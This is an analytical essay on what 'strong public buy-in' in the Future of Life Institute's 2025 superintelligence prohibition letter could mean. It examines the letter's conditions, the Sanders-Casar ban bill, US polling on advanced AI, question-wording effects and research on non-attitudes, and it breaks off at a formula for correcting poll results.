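# What would count as strong public buy-in for superintelligence

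## The condition and what it leaves undefined

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter from October 2025. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform all humans at most or nearly all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition "not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

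Public buy-in here means public support for building superintelligence. The letter does not specify how much support is strong, whose support counts, how long it has to last or who decides that the condition has been met. If nobody can tell when the condition holds, the ban is either permanent in practice or can be ended by anyone who claims to have public support.

### The letter and its signatories

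The online copy of FLI's launch announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated March 2026, but the letter was public by 22 October 2025, when plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, posted its wording to an online forum. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed from the American right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security advisor, from the left. Evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Prince Harry also signed.

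When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the letter, wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he counted 32,214 names. The AI Safety Newsletter later put the figure above 50,000 and described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Neither count measures public opinion, since signatories select themselves.

The vagueness of the second condition probably helped bring this coalition together. In the remarks that Hardin collected, Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue it, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. People who think superintelligence is immoral could sign alongside people who hope to see it built, because neither group had to say how much public support would be enough.

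### How the two conditions work

Prohibition is the default, and because "and" joins the two conditions, the ban cannot be lifted without both agreement among scientists and public support. On a strict reading, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. "Not lifted before" sets only the earliest moment the ban could end, so a government could keep it even after both conditions were met.

The default also determines what counts as evidence. People who want to build superintelligence have to show support for building it, and low support for a ban doesn't show that. If only 30 percent of a country wanted to prohibit superintelligence, the other 70 percent might include people who would regulate it heavily, people who would pause it for ten years and people who had never thought about it, none of whom has bought in. A large majority for strict regulation is also compatible with almost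 any level of support for building superintelligence.

In March 2023, an earlier FLI letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Anyone could check when six months had passed. The 2025 letter's condition instead depends on two judgments, and only the first specifies whose opinion counts (scientists').

### What signatories say the clause is for

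There is no definition of "strong" in FLI's announcement, the paragraph of context that accompanies the statement, or the signatories' remarks that FLI and Mowshowitz gathered. Those remarks do show what some signatories wanted from the letter, and their aims differ.

Bengio gave the most direct reason for requiring public support: the public should have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". This is an argument about who has the right to decide, and it would apply even to a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe. Russell instead described the letter as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His description fits the first condition, on safety, but leaves out the second, on public support. If safety were the whole purpose, public support would matter only as a check on the experts.

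Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added that FLI had asked. FLI had commissioned a poll of Americans, in which 64 percent wanted no superintelligence before it was proven safe, or ever. Aguirre's remark implies that a survey can measure the public's answer and that one country can represent the rest. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by another signatory, suggests consulting far more people and setting a higher bar. Its author signed because everyone would share the risks of superintelligence, while the benefits would reach everyone only if it came about under a "global consensus".

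Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the letter because he found it "basically common sense", though he granted that it was not a detailed policy proposal. He also recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to sell the public on artificial general intelligence, or people would be angry and not allow it. So a company can also get buy-in through marketing. The letter does not distinguish support that people reach on their own from support that an interested party has paid to produce, and anyone testing the condition would have to decide whether both count.

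### The objection to vagueness

Early critics objected mostly to the first condition and to the lack of an enforcement mechanism. In thezvi's account, the policy analyst Dean Ball called the letter counterproductive and argued that any concrete version of it "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would require a global body with nearly unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the letter a "Stop AI" letter. Ball added that he would have stayed silent if the letter had just opposed superintelligence for ever, but "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought the qualification was there to win over people like Ball.

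One of Mowshowitz's readers objected to the buy-in clause, asking whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both criteria. The reader suspected an excuse to suppress AI more or less indefinitely. The historical comparison is too hasty, because people adopted most of those technologies in large numbers, whether or not there was a moral panic, and whether adoption counts as buy-in is a separate question. But the worry has some force, because without a stated threshold, opponents of superintelligence can always answer that support is not yet strong.

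The letter's defenders replied that statements of principle come before their implementation. Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended vague statements of intent because they let people see how many others share a concern and then work out plans. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, offered child labour as a precedent, arguing that campaigners were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

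Tegmark's analogy seems right about the prohibition but weaker about the condition for lifting it. The campaigners' undefined terms concerned what the law would forbid, and legislators could start with the clear cases, such as small children in mines, and settle the boundary later. "Strong public buy-in" concerns when the prohibition ends. Some cases are clear there too, since 10 percent support fails on any reading, but the dispute would arise at the boundary, with developers ready to build and each side citing its own poll. By then everyone would know which side each definition favoured. That is a reason to define the terms early, though not a reason to have refused to sign in 2025. The organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing, among others, faced the same difficulty when they made "broad societal consensus" a condition for heritable changes.

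### What a usable test would need

To turn the clause into a test, someone would have to supply at least five things.

- A question. Pollsters could ask whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, whether a particular developer should build it under particular safeguards, or whether the ban should end. The order of the two conditions matters too, and the letter sets none. If the public answers first, people have to imagine a scientific consensus that does not exist. If they answer afterwards, they can find out what scientists agreed on and who dissented.
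- An electorate, which is the set of people whose support counts, whether they vote or answer a survey. The letter names no country.
- An approval threshold, the share of yes answers or votes at which a proposal counts as approved. A supermajority is any threshold above one half, such as 60 percent or two thirds. "Strong" suggests a supermajority, but the word could also refer to intensity, that is, how strongly each person holds a preference.
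- A duration. A single favourable poll might satisfy the clause, or it might take several years of them. It is also open whether buy-in, once given, can lapse.
- A certifier, meaning a person or body with the authority to declare the condition met. The letter is addressed to nobody in particular, so it could be a legislature, a court, an electoral commission or some new international office.

The threshold is hard to state because a percentage needs a denominator. If 40 million people vote in an electorate of 100 million, and 26 million of them vote yes, the proposal wins 65 percent of the votes cast and clears a 60 percent supermajority. But it fails a turnout quorum of 50 percent, under which the result is valid only if at least half the electorate votes. It also fails an approval quorum of 30 percent, which requires at least that share of the whole electorate to vote yes, since only 26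 percent did. A double majority would add a geographical test by requiring a majority of voters overall and a majority in a set number of regions or countries.

Surveys have no turnout in this sense, but they have other problems. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which is not true of an opt-in online panel. Some respondents give non-attitudes, answers on matters they had no opinion about until the interviewer asked. Researchers distinguish these from informed opinion, which is what people say after they have had balanced information and time to consider it. They also distinguish an opinion from its salience, or how much the issue is on people's minds and affects their votes. To measure how much wording affects a result, they run split-ballot experiments, giving different versions of a question to random parts of the sample. Pre-registration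 means publishing the questions, sample and decision rule before collecting data, so that the organisers cannot choose a favourable rule after seeing the answers.

The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. FLI's announcement defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the context paragraph accompanying the statement uses "essentially all". A system that outperformed all humans at 60 percent of these tasks would meet only the first definition.

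The US government has since made polls about superintelligence harder to interpret. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term covers everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations. Americans who tell pollsters they support super intelligence may soon be thinking of ordinary AI, such as a phone's assistant.

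### A ban without the clause

By contrast, the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, call its ban permanent. They are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

The sponsors introduced the bill on Wednesday 23 September, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* and a second release from Sanders confirms. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, but that was when the sponsors announced the bill. That day's release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)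 noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text.

The definition changed between the announcement and the second release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. In the second release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity. The first wording is much wider than FLI's, since a system could qualify by only matching human performance.

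The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to Stan, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Sanders's office listed the bill's provisions on both September dates, and neither list includes a clause that would lift the ban if there were evidence of public support. Roll Call doesn't describe one either. These are only summaries, so the full text might include such a clause, though it would be odd in a permanent ban. Sanders said at the announcement, "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." But as these sources describe it, the bill gives the public no say beyond what it has through Congress.

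*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that the two companion bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee, and that lifting an enacted ban would take new legislation. The bills face "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the ban passed, Congress would decide whether to end it, and the threshold would be its ordinary rules for making law. FLI's letter looks milder because it foresees that the ban might end, but it could be stricter in practice. Legislators who followed it would need a majority and also proof that scientists agreed and that the public wanted superintelligence built.

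Six months earlier, Sanders himself had proposed a halt that would end once a condition was met, in a bill that the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee in March. The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". People could dispute whether a law safeguards the public, but they would at least know whether Congress had passed one.

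## What the polls show and how wording changes the answer

When Aguirre said FLI had asked the public, he was referring to a survey of 2,000 American adults. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, ran it online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching people by text message and through a panel. The survey comes closer to testing the letter's condition than later polls do, because it separated people who would never allow superintelligence from people who would allow it once it was safe.

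### Three groups and a ceiling

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents read this definition along with six examples, such as making discoveries far beyond human researchers and designing better AI systems. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents answered similar questions about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

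The firm sorted people into three groups according to how they thought each kind of AI should be developed.

| Answer | Group | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | Bought in | 5% | 5% |
| Through normal business processes | Bought in | 11% | 12% |
| Answer not given in the summary | Ambiguous | 16% | 22% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | Not bought in | 34% | 40% |
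| Never | Not bought in | 30% | 17% |

The figures of 11, 12 and 34 percent were calculated by subtraction from the published totals, so rounding could shift them by a point. About 4 percent of people fall outside all three groups. The firm's executive summary gives the answers behind only the two outer groups. It does report that the ambiguous group tended to want national regulators to decide how AI develops.

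The headline figure in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is 64 percent, the sum of the last two rows for superhuman AI. That total combines people who reject superintelligence with people who would accept it "only once it is safe", which is nearly the letter's own first condition. Bryson Gillette accurately describes the 64 percent as not bought in "under current conditions", but people can easily drop that qualifier when they repeat the number.

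The letter asks for public support in addition to scientific consensus, so it matters what these people would say after scientists had agreed. If everyone acted on the answer they gave in 2025, the 34 percent would join the 16 percent who were already bought in, and support would reach 50 percent. The survey's margin of error is 2.2 points, so that figure could be above or below half. If the whole ambiguous group joined too, support would reach 66 percent, just short of two thirds.

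These ceilings could be too high, because people who answered "only after" may have requirements beyond the one stated. In the same survey, 65 percent said that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. Proof that the system is controllable wouldn't remove that objection, and might strengthen it, because whoever controlled the system would hold that power. The ceilings could also be too low, because some of the 30 percent who said "never" were presumably thinking of a technology that nobody knew how to control, and a real scientific consensus might change their minds. Still, 50 percent is a better estimate of potential support than 16 percent, which leaves out everyone with a condition, or the 70 percent who did not say "never".

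### The polls of September 2026

A year later, several organisations polled Americans within a few weeks of each other.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 percent supported it, including 63 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it. The article names no outside client, so the firm may have run the poll for itself. The firm published the result before the sponsors introduced the bill. The question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

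YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults about AI in general for CBS News on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* sums up the result as a wish to slow development but not stop it.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, using NORC's probability-based panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Another 27 percent chose "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

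Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again at the end of September, surveying 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Mousicos names no client for this poll either. This poll comes closest to asking about buy-in directly, and it limits support to at most 42 percent, a figure that includes the undecided.

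These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of 2025. The same firm found 64 percent "not bought in" one autumn and 58 percent opposed the next, but the six-point difference doesn't establish that resistance fell. People who would have answered "only once it is safe" in 2025 had to choose between support and opposition in 2026, and the firm switched from polling adults to polling registered voters. The AP-NORC figure of 64 percent doesn't confirm the 2025 result either, because it is the share of people who dislike the present pace of AI. Some of them may want superintelligence in twenty years, while some people outside that group may be content with the pace because they think superintelligence is far off.

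Polls on nearly the same question can differ widely within a month. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of the voters in one poll said AI was moving too fast, which was 14 points below AP-NORC's figure for adults. The gap probably comes from differences in the sample and questionnaire rather than a change in opinion over two weeks. Such differences could just as easily produce a false trend over a year. Measuring a real trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample each time.

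### An experiment that found almost no effect

In April 2023, after FLI's earlier letter had called for a six-month pause, YouGov tested whether its own question had biased the result. It divided respondents into three groups and asked them all whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The first group saw only the question, and 58 percent supported a pause. The second group read beforehand that technology leaders had called for the pause, and 61 percent supported it. The third group read arguments from both sides, and 60 percent supported it. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried.

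That qualification matters because the three versions differed in their introductions but asked about the same pause and offered the same kind of answer. A sentence or two about who supports a proposal may have little effect once a respondent has understood the proposal itself.

Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 American adults from an online panel and weighted the results to match the population. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, while one of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than a thousand. It also told them that other leaders disagreed, and it offered a neutral answer. Support was 51 percent and opposition 25 percent, while 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know.

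Rethink Priorities attributed the lower support to its more neutral framing, but the middle option probably contributed too. In YouGov's two-sided version, 60 percent supported the pause, 21 percent opposed it, and 19 percent were uncommitted. Support was nine points lower in Rethink's poll, where about five of those points correspond to a larger uncommitted share (24 percent) and four to greater opposition. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed, because Rethink changed both the framing and the answer options and used a different sample.

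Whether a poll offers a middle option can determine whether a plan meets the threshold for buy-in. If the threshold is 55 percent, a plan might fail with 51 percent support when the poll includes a middle option but pass with 60 percent when it doesn't. Forcing a choice also produces more answers from people who had no opinion, a risk Rethink raised about its own questions.

### Asking about a ban or about building

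Changing the alternative makes a much larger difference. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that when the choice was between a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards.

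So support for a ban was 42 points lower when voters could choose standards instead. An advocate could truthfully cite either number. The institute interprets the 63 percent as rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition, and that seems right. The standards also gained support from their description, which promised guardrails to prevent AI from being used for bioweapons or from evading human control. A respondent who believed that description had little safety reason left to prefer a ban.

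The institute used opt-in panels and describes no random assignment to different versions, so this was not a split-ballot experiment. It does say that it worded a ban on local data centres identically when pairing it with two different alternatives. Support for the ban was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules and 38 percent when the alternative had guardrails. That 19-point drop is good evidence that people judge a ban by what would happen without it.

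In the same survey, 82 percent of voters agreed with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Yet only 21 percent preferred a ban on AI more powerful than today's systems to standards, even though the ban would last only until research proved the systems safe. The ban is broader, since AI can surpass today's systems without being smarter than humans, but the question format surely matters as well. Respondents can agree with a sensible-sounding condition without giving anything up, whereas choosing a ban over standards means giving up the standards.

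FLI's survey shows that people easily endorse several approaches when they rate each one separately. In the survey, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Regulating AI like software and regulating it like pharmaceuticals were also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause. At least 64 percent therefore supported the software model, so at least 37 percent must have supported both this model and heavy regulation. The answers show a general wish for oversight, but not which system people would pick.

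None of these questions measures support for building superintelligence. Even the 66 percent who chose standards over a ban accepted only that systems more powerful than today's could go ahead under those standards.

### Adding "until it is safe"

People find a pause easier to accept when it has an end condition. In July and August 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". According to *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 percent were in favour, 16 percent were opposed and 17 percent were not sure. In FLI's survey, 64 percent supported a pause with a safety condition.

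By comparison, 48 percent of respondents to a Politico poll in September 2026 favoured pausing development of more advanced AI models, and 31 percent favoured continuing. As reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, that question included no condition for ending the pause. The missing clause may explain part of the gap of almost 20 points, but Politico also asked about a broader class of AI and offered continued development as an explicit alternative. An experiment that changed only the clause would show how much support it adds, but none of these polls did that.

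The clause brings together people who disagree about the goal. Someone who expects safety to take two years can support the pause as a short delay, while someone who thinks safety is impossible can support it as a permanent ban. The 2025 letter gained signatories in a similar way.

When a poll asks about building superintelligence, a clause about proven safety favors those who want to build it. To answer "Would you support superintelligence if scientists had proven it safe?", people have to assume that the hardest problem is solved, and many who say yes would doubt any actual announcement of proof. This is a reason to ask the public only after the scientists have reported, rather than treat an earlier hypothetical yes as support.

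### Naming China

Developers and officials often argue that the US must build powerful AI before China does. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 included that argument in one of the answer choices. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that about eight in ten voters chose careful development, to manage potential risks to the US, and two in ten chose rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China.

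That is a weak result for the argument from competition, particularly since the pollsters drew the sample at random from a national voter file. But the poll can't isolate the effect of the word "China", because the careful option also gave a reason, managing risk, and no version of the question left both reasons out. The question also had no middle option, so people who wanted a moderate pace probably chose the careful one.

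Other polls had similar results. In one reported by TIME, large majorities of voters were sceptical of competing with China by racing ahead without domestic regulation. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Naming China in the question also changes what a yes means. Suppose 60 percent of Americans would build superintelligence if China were about to, but only 35 percent would build it if both countries could verifiably stop. The gap comes from people who would build it only because they fear losing a race. A treaty could satisfy most of them, so counting them as supporters would treat their second choice as their first. A fair poll would ask about both situations.

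### Putting the risks first, and the Blue Rose dispute

Material that respondents read before a question can change their answers, though its content seems to matter more than its style. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Americans on the online platform Prolific between January and May 2026, and analyzed 815 responses. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and then answered again. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without words that attribute human qualities to software. A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks.

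The warnings substantially changed people's views of matters such as loss of control and AI's impact on society, but the human-sounding language did not. The warning group read several pages of one-sided argument, far more than a poll question contains, so the experiment doesn't show that one sentence about risk would have the same influence. It does show that views can shift within a single session, so surveys should control what they present first. The experiment measured opinions immediately after reading, and repeated measurements would be needed to see whether the change lasted.

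A dispute over a 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, concerned this problem. The report's opening slides describe AI as arriving in an economy that Americans already think is "rigged" (Blue Rose Research, 2026). The firm found that 69 percent of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful".

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected that the firm behind the survey had presented loaded language before measuring people's views. It also criticised questions with false choices, such as one between helping American workers and giving tech companies incentives that would let them profit "while eliminating jobs". ITIF noted that the last part of the survey report tested how well messages increased support for Democrats. It found no credible basis for one message's claim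 that AI was projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years.

ITIF is right to criticize the question on workers, because a respondent who thinks incentives for companies would create jobs has no suitable answer. Its complaint about the headline is less convincing. It would have preferred Blue Rose to lead with the near-even split on AI's future, 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic, and it dismissed the superintelligence question as a "science-fiction hypothetical". But the 2025 letter is about that hypothetical, and optimism about AI in general is weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence.

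The 69 percent figure is still poor evidence on buy-in. It measures what people predict, and a person could expect harm from superintelligence as things stand but accept it under strict conditions. If the loaded questions came first, they may also have raised the number. ITIF does not quote the superintelligence question or say where it appeared in the questionnaire, so we can't tell from its article how large any bias was. Blue Rose could have measured it by randomising the question order.

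### Defining the term

FLI's survey roughly shows how much the definition matters, because the same people judged two levels of AI with the same answer options. The share saying "never" rose from 17 percent for expert-level AI to 30 percent for superhuman AI, while the share already bought in barely moved, from 17 to 16 percent. If safety were proven, buy-in could reach at most 57 percent for expert-level AI and 50 percent for superhuman AI. A developer planning to build superhuman AI could therefore raise that maximum by seven points by asking about expert-level AI instead.

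Other pollsters have used different definitions. Verasight asked about AI that outperforms humans at "most tasks", and Bryson Gillette asked in 2026 about AI smarter than humans at "nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Common Dreams describes the systems that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban as capable of surpassing human cognition and of resisting attempts to shut them down. A poll question that included resistance to shutdown in its definition would build the danger into the term. Almost nobody would support such a system, but their opposition would be little evidence of how they view one that people could shut down.

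President Trump's order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) has also made the word "superintelligence" less reliable. The full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, instructs the executive branch not to acknowledge the term "Artificial Intelligence" where it has a choice. It also describes today's frontier systems as increasingly representing "a new era of Super Intelligence". Anyone who adopts this usage will think superintelligence already exists, so a poll asking whether it should ever be built will make no sense to them.

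The usage may also change. Within 60 days of the order, by 28 November, the president's science adviser must propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, which could be narrower or broader than the present definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House has used the term for America.gov, a chatbot-style portal where people can ask about government services, so people will meet it in ordinary settings. The confusion could lower support as well as raise it, since someone who dislikes data centres might tell a pollster that they oppose super intelligence.

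Trump began promoting the new name at the United Nations on 22 September, after the CBS News and Data for Progress polls were complete. AP-NORC asked about "AI". Bryson Gillette's late-September survey used the affected word but defined it, which should have limited the confusion. Future surveys would do better to describe what the system can do and leave out the name.

### Requiring several wordings to pass

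No single wording is neutral on every point. One remedy is to fix several wordings in advance, give each to a separate random part of a probability sample, and declare buy-in only if support for building clears the threshold in all of them. A set of four might be:

- Do you support or oppose building AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, under the safeguards described?
- Should the ban on building such AI end, or should it stay in force?
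- Should such AI be built now under these safeguards, built only after further conditions are met, or never built?
- If other countries, including China, verifiably agreed not to build such AI, should the US still build it?

All four versions would need the same description of the safeguards and scientific findings, and the same "not sure" option. Half of each group would read the benefits first, and the other half would read the risks first. In the third question, only "now" would count as a yes, because people who want further conditions have not yet agreed. A campaign that did well on the ban question would still have to show that people wanted superintelligence built.

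Opponents could add a wording that could never win support, such as one about a machine that resists shutdown, and supporters could try to remove every difficult question. Both sides would therefore have to agree on a short list before data collection began, and an independent researcher could settle any remaining disputes. The fourth question will probably be the most contested, because a government that sees no prospect of such an agreement may call it irrelevant.

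Requiring four passes also makes the test harder to pass than its stated threshold implies, because any one sample can fall short by chance. Suppose true support is 62 percent under every wording, the threshold is 60 percent, and each wording is tested on a simple random sample of 1,000 people. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so each result has roughly a 90 percent chance of passing. The chance that all four pass is 0.90 to the fourth power, or about two in three. With 4,000 people per wording, it rises to about 98 percent. The organisers would have to choose the sample size along with the threshold, or a proposal with enough support could fail because the survey was too small.

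## Answers from people who have no opinion

People sometimes answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Pollsters can't tell these answers, called non-attitudes, apart from real opinions. A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't remove non-attitudes. Political scientists have studied them since the 1960s, mostly with questions about ordinary government policy.

### Answers that looked random

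The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and asked them the same policy questions more than once. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

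Two patterns counted against the explanation that people had simply changed their minds. First, the overall percentages hardly moved, so almost every change of mind in one direction would have needed a matching one in the other. Second, a person's 1956 answer predicted their 1960 answer as well as their 1958 answer did. If opinions had been drifting, the 1958 answer should have predicted it better.

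Converse proposed that each question divided the public into people with firm views that never changed and people who answered at random. He called this the "black and white" model. If it was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been guessing, so knowing their 1958 answer shouldn't help to predict their 1960 answer. The model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought a small number of people had really changed their minds on those.

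The model also gives a rough estimate of how many people were guessing. If a share h of respondents has firm views and everyone else flips a coin each time, the share who take the same side twice is h + (1 − h)/2. Setting that equal to 65 percent gives h = 30 percent, so about 70 percent of the people who answered a typical question would have been guessing. On the question about private business, Converse estimated that less than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion.

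### Opinions about laws that do not exist

A question about an invented law reveals guessing more directly than repeated interviews do, because nobody can have formed an opinion of the law beforehand. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of this research, reports that when George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, 33 percent took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and between 26 and 31 percent gave an opinion.

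Some of those answers were based on guesses about what the question meant. One of Schuman and Presser's bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have inferred from the name that it would control inflation, and supported it because they wanted lower inflation, though they had no opinion on the bill itself. Smith found this kind of inference in several of the studies. Any attempt to correct a poll has to account for it, because people without an opinion may lean heavily to one side.

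American researchers had found that less educated people were the most likely to give opinions on invented issues. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, showed that a significant minority of the British public would do so too. But in their study, people with more interest in politics gave more pseudo-opinions, according to the blog post *Fictitious Knowledge* (2009). Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green later asked people whether they had heard of various new political parties, some of them fictitious, and found that close attention to politics did not guarantee accuracy (UnHerd, 2021). A pollster therefore can't solve the problem by interviewing only people who say they follow the news.

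### Why answers change

Christopher Achen reanalysed the Michigan interviews in 1975 and concluded that measurement error was "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents" (quoted in Smith). On this reading, people have stable attitudes but give different answers to the same vague question on different days. For example, the question that fitted Converse's model best asked about electric power and housing together, so someone who wanted public housing and private power companies could answer either way without changing their mind.

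Converse had anticipated this objection. He picked out people who had raised a subject on their own elsewhere in the interview, and their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much more stable. If the questions were defective, he reasoned, these people's answers should have been unstable too. This is a good reply but not a decisive one, because people who care about a subject probably hold views far from the middle, so a vague question is less likely to change their answer from yes to no or from no to yes.

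If Converse is right, the organisers of a test of buy-in have to identify the people who are guessing and discount their answers. If Achen is right, discounting those answers would throw away real opinions, and the organisers should instead write clearer questions and average the answers to several of them.

In 1992 John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations for and against a policy, and that they answer from whichever ones come to mind. This explanation doesn't assume that people lack views or that the questions are bad. Zaller (2012), looking back at his 1992 book, listed "top-of-the-head attitudes" among its main ideas and both Converse and Achen among its sources.

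Suppose someone has three considerations in favour of superintelligence (say, cures for disease, economic growth and staying ahead of China) and two against. If three of the five come to mind at random and the majority decides, this person will say yes 70 percent of the time. Two interviews with the same person could easily produce opposite answers. If a news story then adds two more considerations against, the chance of a yes falls to 37 percent, even though the person still believes everything they believed before.

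On this account, support depends on what people have recently read and what the questionnaire brings to mind, so there is no single true level of support for a poll to measure. Organisers would have to control the context, repeat the survey at different times and report a range.

Smith's review supports parts of all three accounts. He found substantial evidence that many survey answers conceal a lack of opinion, but he doubted that such answers are purely random. He also thought that Converse's two groups were the ends of a continuum, with weak and changeable attitudes in between. That seems the most sensible view of public opinion on superintelligence, because few people have had to think about the subject, but it concerns things they care about, such as their jobs and safety.

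### Correcting a result

Even so, the simple division into people with and without opinions is useful, because it shows how far a poll result could be off. Let q be the share of respondents who have no opinion, and r the probability that one of them says yes. Let s be support among people who do have an opinion. The observed share of yes answers, Y, is then

Y = (1 − q)s + qr

and solving for s gives

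s = (Y − qr) / (1 − q).

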